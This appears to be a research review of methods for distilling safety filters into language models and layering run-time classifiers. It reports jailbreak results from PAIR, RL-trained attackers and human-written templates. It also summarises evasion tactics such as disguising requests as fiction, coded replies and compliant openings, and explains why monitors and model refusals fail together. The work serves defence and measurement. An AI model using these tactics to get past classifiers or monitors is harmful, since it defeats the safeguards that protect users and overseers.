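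How safe the student becomes depends heavily on the instruction. The team had a language model write 30 candidate instructions and measured how often each changed the frozen model's answer from unsafe to safe. They then trained students with a weak, a medium and a strong instruction, using 96 harmful prompts and between 96 and 960 harmless ones. The original Qwen3-0.6B answered 83% of HarmBench requests harmfully. The weak instruction changed 11% of this model's answers from unsafe to safe, and students trained with it still answered 73% of HarmBench requests harmfully on average. The strong instruction changed 77.5%, and its students answered 5% harmfully. As with a filter, the student can be expected to learn only as much protection as the target displays.

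The main runs used 40,000 SafeChain prompts and the strong instruction:

| Model | HarmBench before | HarmBench after OPSA | Harmless prompts refused after OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.0% | 0.3% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.7% | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 88.2% | 25.0% | 6.3% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 70.8% | 4.8% | 4.1% |

The last column averages XSTest and WildBenign. All five models refused less than 2% of these prompts before training. OPSA had a better overall safety score than Fu and colleagues' version of ThinkSafe on every model, which they attribute to on-policy training. However, the ThinkSafe data may have come from the original, milder instruction. Changing only the instruction cut the harmful rate from 73% to 5% in the smaller experiment, so a difference in instructions could account for some of OPSA's lead.

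Han and colleagues make the teacher safer than the student in a different way. Models often refuse a blunt request but comply when a user disguises it, for example as a scene in a screenplay. In their method, on-policy consistency training (OPCT), the student answers the disguised request. The teacher, a frozen copy of the model, then scores each token of that answer as a reply to the blunt request. Training uses reverse KL, which penalises the student for tokens that the teacher would be unlikely to use in its refusal.

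The training prompts were 100 harmful HarmBench requests disguised by PAIR, an automated attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies. The Qwen3-4B student wrote eight answers to each prompt in each of 18 passes, or 14,400 in all. The test used 100 different requests, disguised in the same way. Before training, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 32%, 38% and 36% of the test requests, and after training to 0%, 0% and 1%.

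Ordinary fine-tuning on the copy's refusals did almost as well on this test, with attack success rates of 0%, 4% and 0%. But it made gpt-oss-20b refuse many more harmless requests and reduced its accuracy on three general benchmarks to single digits. OPCT preserved more of that accuracy, a difference that attack success rates alone would not have shown.

SafeSteer creates its teacher by adding a vector to the model's activations, which makes the model refuse both harmful and harmless prompts. To keep the student from learning to refuse everything, Li and colleagues train only on harmful prompts and apply the reverse KL loss only to the 50 tokens that the vector promotes most consistently. Training on 100 harmful prompts lowered the average attack success rate from 4.6% to 1.5% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 2.9% to 0.9% on Qwen3-4B. The rate fell less on the Llama models, from 5.3% to 4.1% on Llama-3.2-3B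 and from 3.8% to 3.5% on Llama-3-8B. The learning rate for the Llama models was a tenth of that for the Qwen models, which may explain some of the difference. General ability hardly changed on any of the four models.

Restricting the sum to 50 tokens also moves its minimum. Let s(v) and t(v) be the student's and teacher's probabilities for token v. The loss as written adds up s(v) · log(s(v)/t(v)) over those 50 tokens. It is lowest when s(v) is t(v)/e, or about 37% of the teacher's probability, because the student can move the remaining probability to the omitted tokens without increasing the loss. If the teacher gives a probability of 0.99 to one of the 50 tokens that begins a refusal, the student that minimises the loss gives it only 0.36. A short training run may stop far from this minimum, and SafeSteer had the lowest attack success rates on the Qwen models at full sampling temperature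 too. But training longer with this loss could reduce the protection.

### Repeated and adaptive attacks

Most of these tests draw only one or a few answers to each request. Fu and colleagues instead tried four kinds of jailbreak on 159 HarmBench requests. For the human-written jailbreaks, they used 113 templates and sampled three answers for each, making 339 attempts per request. The answers were judged by a classifier supplied with HarmBench, whereas ThinkSafe's training data had been selected with Llama Guard, so the results are less likely to be explained by errors that the filter and the judge share. The results are for Qwen3-8B.

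| Attack | Attempts per request | Harmful share of attempts: base / ThinkSafe / OPSA | Requests broken at least once: base / ThinkSafe / OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written jailbreaks | 339 | 31.5% / 1.4% / 0.7% | 100% / 90.6% / 61.6% |
| Supplied compliant opening | 3 | 13.0% / 0.2% / 0% | 21.4% / 0.6% / 0% |
| Persuasive rewording | 15 | 11.0% / 1.5% / 1.0% | 39.0% / 14.5% / 8.8% |
| PAIR | 3 | 29.8% / 8.6% / 12.8% | 39.0% / 13.8% / 15.7% |

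On the human-written jailbreaks, OPSA reduced the share of successful attempts 45-fold, to 0.7%, but at least one attempt still succeeded on 61.6% of the requests. If the successful attempts had been spread evenly over all requests, about 91% of the requests would have had at least one in 339 tries. The actual percentage was lower because the successful attempts were concentrated on certain requests.

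False alarms could explain some of the broken requests. With 339 answers per request, a classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 500 would flag at least one answer to about half of the requests, but would raise the average by only 0.2 percentage points.

The supplied opening produced no harmful answers in 477 attempts on the OPSA student. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or higher if attempts at the same request tend to succeed or fail together. The attack was also fairly mild, since it placed a sentence about giving clear instructions, with no harmful content, at the start of the model's private reasoning. A model can stop more easily after that sentence than after 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the test Qi and colleagues used in their work on recovery training.

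PAIR was the most successful attack per attempt against both students. Although OPSA was trained on-policy, it did worse than ThinkSafe against PAIR on three of the five models. The advantage also varied on the human-written jailbreaks. On R1-Distill-8B, 20.9% of attempts succeeded against OPSA and 10.8% against ThinkSafe. With either method, at least one attempt succeeded for nearly every request.

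Han and colleagues also tested a stronger attacker, Qwen2.5-7B trained by reinforcement learning to write jailbreaks against each defended model separately, with a higher reward for more harmful replies. On held-out requests, it succeeded about 97% of the time against the undefended models and close to 0% of the time against the OPCT students. The paper gives inconsistent average success rates against the students trained by ordinary fine-tuning (5%, 13% and 87% in different places), so the size of OPCT's advantage over them is uncertain.

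An attacker may also fail because it is hard to train. Reinforcement learning needs some attempts to score better than others, and a model that refuses nearly everything gives the attacker little to learn from. An attacker that had first practised on a weaker model might do better. Even if no attack succeeds on 100 test requests, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%.

### What could explain the different results

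The table compares the studies on the points that matter most for distilling a filter. Its last column names a test and gives the approximate 95% upper limit on the rate of harm if that test detects no harm.

| Study | Who writes the training answers | KL direction | Least familiar test | Limit after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallego | Base model, then revised | Forward | New requests of the same kind | 7%, if there were 42 prompts |
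| Lee and colleagues, ThinkSafe | Base model with an instruction | Forward | Jailbreaks from WildJailbreak | 1% on StrongREJECT |
| Lee and colleagues, SafeChain | A larger model | Forward | The same | 1% on StrongREJECT |
| Fu and colleagues | Student | Both, per token | PAIR | 0.6% on supplied openings |
| Han and colleagues | Student | Reverse, per token | Attacker trained against each model | 3% |
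| Li and colleagues | Student | Reverse, on 50 tokens | Red-team questions | 0.6% on AdvBench |

The direction of KL cannot explain why ThinkSafe reduced harm on Qwen3-8B and SafeChain increased it, because both minimise forward KL on fixed answers that a guard model accepted. Both also drew on the same collection of prompts, but they differ in who wrote the answers, which prompts were kept and whether an instruction encouraged refusals. The all-five rule also failed to help when Qwen3-8B trained on its own answers without the instruction, so the choice of prompts and the instruction are more likely explanations than who wrote the answers. STAR-1's success with a larger teacher also supports this.

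The one direct comparison of KL directions found small differences. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B with each version of the OPSA loss:

| Loss | Average rate of harmful answers | Average refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 11.8% | 10.3% |
| Reverse KL | 13.6% | 8.5% |
| Equal mixture | 15.4% | 6.4% |

Forward KL gave the least harm and the most refusals, while the mixture gave the most harm and the fewest refusals. If the direction of the KL divergence were responsible, the mixture should fall between the other two losses. Each loss had only one training run, so variation between runs could have produced this order. Fu and colleagues also applied all three losses token by token, which avoided excessive refusals in the WildJailbreak experiment. A filter that judges only finished answers provides no token-level target, so the comparison may not apply to it.

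The evidence for on-policy training is stronger, but mainly for preserving other abilities and resisting certain attacks. OPSA and OPCT each did better than fine-tuning in several tests, but fine-tuning matched OPCT on the fixed jailbreaks and beat OPSA against PAIR on some models. In all but one of the experiments where the student wrote its own training answers, the teacher was also a model with token probabilities. The exception was Lee and colleagues' GRPO run, which used a guard model as the reward and reduced harm less than ThinkSafe did.

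The studies that report success measured reductions in fairly common harm. The base models gave harmful answers to between a few per cent and nearly 90% of harmful requests, so training could draw on many failures and clear refusals. The largest test was Fu and colleagues', which used human-written jailbreaks in about 54,000 attempts per model. The best student responded harmfully in 0.7% of attempts. RePULSe's tests were about as large, but had no run-time filter for comparison. Redwood's injury filter had an estimated failure rate of 0.0022%. Showing that a student was equally reliable on comparable prompts would take about 140,000 answers without a failure.

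## Running a filter on top of the distilled model

A developer who serves the model from its own computers can distil the filter and still run it. Distillation makes harmful answers uncommon, and the filter then rejects most of those that remain. GUARD works this way. In Kim and colleagues' first experiment, training cut the average number of draws per accepted text from 435 to 2.4.

The average number of draws is 1 divided by the acceptance rate. If the filter accepts 99.9% of the student's answers, the system needs an average of 1.001 draws per accepted answer, or about 0.1% more generation than the student alone. But the filter still has to check every answer. If a check takes a quarter as much compute as writing the answer, the whole system uses about 25.1% more compute than the unfiltered student, and nearly all of the increase comes from checking. Distillation reduces the number of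 repeated draws but not the compute needed for each check. The student still needs many draws on some jailbreak prompts, so the system still needs a limit on the number of draws.

### Redwood's extra head

Redwood had set aside step 2, the distilled generator, because it would mainly save computation, and in 2022 the team described an easier way to do that. A generator reliable enough to need no filter would have required new reinforcement learning algorithms designed for very rare failures, but an ordinary algorithm could make the generator about 99.9% reliable. The classifier could be an extra head on the generator, a small output layer that reuses the computation already done to write the text. Checking would then take almost no extra computation, and filtering would increase the total by only about 0.1%.

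Redwood did not build this system. The team expected combining the generator and the classifier in one model to cause some loss, which they hoped would be small. They later added that the question was subtler than they had thought and that they no longer completely stood by their claims. The 99.9% figure was a guess about what ordinary training could achieve. The argument was about efficiency, so it did not establish how often the generator and the classifier would fail together.

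Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested something close to the extra head. They retrained only the last layer of a large Claude model to recognise prompts seeking help with biological weapons. By their illustrative estimate, this detector added 4.25% to the model's computation, and it did slightly better than a separate classifier that would add about 25%. They also tried linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the model's internal activations. The better probes added between 0.1% and 3% and did at least as well as a separate classifier that added 2%.

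The retrained layer branches off from the original model and leaves its weights unchanged, so this design avoids the loss that Redwood expected. The team preferred it to training the robustness into the model's behaviour, which could harm other abilities, complicate training and make later fixes harder. However, the human-written attacks in the test set targeted other classifiers, so the results don't measure how well these detectors resist attacks aimed at them.

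### Classifiers in deployed systems

Anthropic has published the most detailed results on run-time classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) guarded a Claude model with two classifiers, one for the user's prompt and one for the answer. They trained both on examples that language models generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if that probability is too high. The user can therefore read the answer while the model is still writing it. The estimate is similar to 1 − V, the chance that the filter will reject the finished answer, which takes a lot of computation to estimate by sampling. Such a system refuses instead of sampling another answer, so every false rejection means a refusal for the user.

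Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that automated jailbreak attempts concerning chemical weapons succeeded 86% of the time against a safety-trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 4.4% of the time when the classifiers were added. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

Sharma and colleagues also compared the contributions of training and filtering. They took a random tenth of the queries from a programme in which people tried to extract answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as successful if the answer was at least half as detailed as one from a model trained only to be helpful.

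| System | Share of queries that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Model trained only to be helpful | about 16% |
| With safety training | about 14% |
| With safety training and the input classifier | 2% |
| With safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Safety training prevented about one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The classifiers let through only about one in 28 of the rest, even though the attackers had written these queries to get past the classifiers. But the classifiers in this programme were so strict that they refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved version let through even fewer attacks while refusing about 1.7% of ordinary traffic, although the attackers had no chance to adapt to it. The safety training was general, so a student distilled from the classifiers themselves might have done better.

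Further testing showed that judging the answer alone works against disguised requests only if the answer is in plain language. An attacker can tell the model to reply in code, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", and the answer then looks harmless to anyone who has not read the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore trained classifiers to judge the answer together with the prompt. In their final system, a linear probe on the model's activations screens every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores.

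In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. The computation figures are relative to the earlier classifiers.

| System | Computation | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and answer | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
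| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the computation of the model it guards, so Redwood was roughly right that checking could require almost no extra computation. The evidence that the final system is also the most robust is weaker. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts gives a 95% upper limit of about 24 per million, which is above the 19 per million measured for the earliest system. The bounties and questions also changed between rounds.

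Google DeepMind uses probes to screen requests to its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that a probe combined with the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. The miss rates were well above 1%:

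| Type of harmful prompt | Missed by the probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Short, plain requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Conversations that gradually become harmful | 26% | 14% |
| Requests hidden in a story | 42% | 21% |

These classifiers judged only prompts, in a field where attackers and defenders ask similar questions. The figures may not apply to a filter that judges answers, but they show that the miss rate depends heavily on the kind of attack.

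### When both layers miss the same harm

If the student gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 times and the filter misses one in 100 of those answers, a harmful answer gets through once in 100,000 times. A miss rate measured on other harmful answers may not apply here, because training against the same filter changes which harmful answers the student still gives.

Suppose the base model answers a prompt harmfully 10% of the time and the filter misses 1% of those answers. Then 9.9% of all answers are harmful ones that the filter rejects, and 0.1% are harmful ones that it accepts. Perfect distillation removes the 9.9% and leaves a student that answers harmfully about 0.11% of the time. Running the same filter on this student changes nothing, because the filter accepts every answer the student can still give, so the filtered student is exactly as safe as the filtered base model.

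Running the same filter again on the distilled model can correct errors in distillation, but it adds no protection beyond what the filter gave the base model unless the student has also learned to avoid harm that the filter misses. The student could learn this by generalising from rejected answers to similar ones. But if training rewards a high safety score, the student could become more likely to give harmful answers that the filter wrongly scores as safe.

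For partial overlap, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* gives the rate at which two layers fail together on the same input:

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and ρ is the correlation between the failures. For failure rates of 0.001 and 0.01, a correlation of just 0.1 gives 0.00032, which is 32 times the product. At a correlation of about 0.31, the filter fails on every input on which the student fails, and the rate is back to 0.001. A correlation that looks weak can thus cancel most of the benefit of a second layer.

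In 2022, Redwood gave a reason to expect less overlap. A generator and a classifier that start from the same pretrained model should have roughly the same knowledge, so the classifier should be able to learn to recognise any injury that the generator can learn to write reliably. This assumes that the classifier has equivalent training data. If nobody has labelled examples of some kind of harm, the classifier may not recognise it, even if the pretrained model has the relevant knowledge.

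Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured how much a model's refusals overlap with what separate safety classifiers flag. The study worded each of 647 harmful requests indirectly, directly and bluntly, keeping the intent the same. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, answered 12 of the blunt requests and 340 of the indirect ones at least once in eight tries. The classifiers scored only the request, with thresholds set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. The table shows how many of the indirect requests they flagged.

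| Classifier | Flagged among requests Gemma refused | Flagged among requests Gemma answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe on Gemma's activations | 67% | 21% |

Multiplying the two miss rates underestimates how often both safeguards fail, most clearly for the direct wording. Gemma answered 71 of the 647 requests, and Qwen3Guard missed 11% of all 647. If these failures were independent, Gemma would have answered about 8 of the requests that Qwen3Guard missed, but it answered about 22. Adding more classifiers helped little. Of the 21 possible pairs among the seven classifiers tested, 15 missed the same requests more often than independence would predict. Flagging a request when either classifier in a pair flagged it never beat the best single classifier at the same 1% false alarm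 rate.

Karne attributes the overlap to wording. When a request was less explicit, the activations of both Gemma and Qwen3Guard indicated less harm. Qwen3Guard flagged 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. Shifting Qwen3Guard's activations towards those of blunt requests, without changing the text, raised that share to 100%.

A filter that judges answers might share fewer failures with the model, because an answer can be explicit even when the request is not. However, the study did not train Gemma against any of these classifiers, and training a student against its own filter would probably make their failures overlap more.

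### Separate classifiers for training and deployment

One possible remedy is to train the student against one classifier and filter its answers with another. There appears to be no published test of this. If the student still gives harmful answers at a rate of 0.001 and the training classifier accepts all of them, the combined rate depends on what share of them the deployment classifier also accepts. If it accepts 1%, the combined rate is the hoped-for 0.00001, but if it accepts half, the rate is 0.0005. A developer can estimate this share by collecting answers that the training classifier accepts but people judge harmful, and running the deployment classifier on them. The developer should also avoid using the deployment classifier to choose between versions of the student, since that would favour versions whose harmful answers it misses.

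Using classifiers from different companies may not be enough. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites earlier work that found correlated errors across language models from different vendors, and a similar finding by Knight and Leveson about separately written versions of the same program.

Combining different kinds of classifier may help more. On about 7,000 exchanges from human attacks, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and that combining the probe with the classifier stopped more attacks. But in Karne's study, the probes had much the same weakness as the other classifiers. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a probe normally distinguished harmful from harmless prompts well, but it blocked none of the prompts that an attacker had optimised against it. That attacker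 could compute the probe's score, which users of a commercial service normally can't do. Distillation also changes the student's activations, so the developer would have to retrain or at least retest the probe on the finished student.

Another option is to train the deployment classifier on the failures it shares with the model. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests, each in all three wordings. The fine-tuned classifier flagged 89% of new indirect requests that Gemma answered, up from 24%. However, it also flagged 9.4% of harmless prompts containing words such as "kill", up from 0.4%. A developer could also train the classifier on harmful answers from the student that the filter had accepted, once people had found and labelled some.

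### Where no filter can be kept

These filters don't help once the weights are public or stolen, because whoever runs the model can leave out a separate classifier or ignore an extra head or probe included with the weights. The only protection left is the student's own training, which is vulnerable to further training and to users who write the opening of the model's response. The developer also cannot correct copies that people have already downloaded.
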